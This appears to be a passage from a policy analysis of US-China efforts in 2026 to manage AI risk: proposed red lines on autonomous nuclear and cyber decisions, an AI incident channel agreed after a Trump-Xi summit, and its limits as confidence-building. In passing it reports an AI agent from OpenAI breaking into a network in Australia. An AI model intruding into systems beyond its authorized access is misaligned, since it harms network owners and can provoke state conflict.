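AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes safeguards that two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts proposed in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit red lines against letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify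 different degrees of autonomy.

Neither government publicly endorsed these proposals. They address accidents and decisions that machines make too quickly for people to intervene. A president who deliberately ordered the sabotage of a rival's AI project would not break any of the red lines about autonomy, because a human would have made the decision. The proposals could still help if datacenters counted as protected infrastructure, but it is unclear from Jiang's examples whether they do.

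Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the statements compared in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They would also speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit brought no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted when the talks ended that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement.

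The channel could stop an accident from turning into a war. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government network, as OpenAI's did in Australia, Washington could tell Beijing before Chinese investigators drew their own conclusions, but only if the White House knew about the break-in. Al-Sayed compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States set up under a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union and which still exchanges messages with its Russian counterpart around the clock. The center's notifications mostly concern the governments' own actions. But private companies develop frontier AI, and some of this year's break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies.

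As of mid-November, public statements did not say who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The record of the existing military hotline is also discouraging. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage argues that hotlines may also be too slow for automated conflict unless governments have prepared for such cases in advance.

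The political signals were also mixed. A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

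Trump and Xi reached an understanding about military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent described it in two slightly different ways on television the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should go ahead without human involvement. Covert sabotage might fall under the first version but not the second. If the understanding covers sabotage, it would rule out hidden code that attacks a rival's datacenter without a human order. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

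Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. They are voluntary, have no means of verification or enforcement, and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. In the model's terms, they may lower each side's fear of being attacked and its chance of mistaking an accident for sabotage. They do little to reduce the preventive motive, because neither government has accepted limits on its AI projects, opened them to inspectors, or promised not to attack the other's. AsiaOne reported that Bessent, in the same interview in which he praised the Shenzhen understanding, called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That remark would have done little to reassure a Chinese planner who feared that lead.

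Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. One modest next step would be to use the incident channel for routine messages, including the advance notice of major new models that Brundage suggests. Staff at the nuclear centers stay in practice by sending routine notifications. Officials who exchanged messages about AI every week would be more likely to answer during a crisis, and each side would have some record of whether the other's past messages were true.
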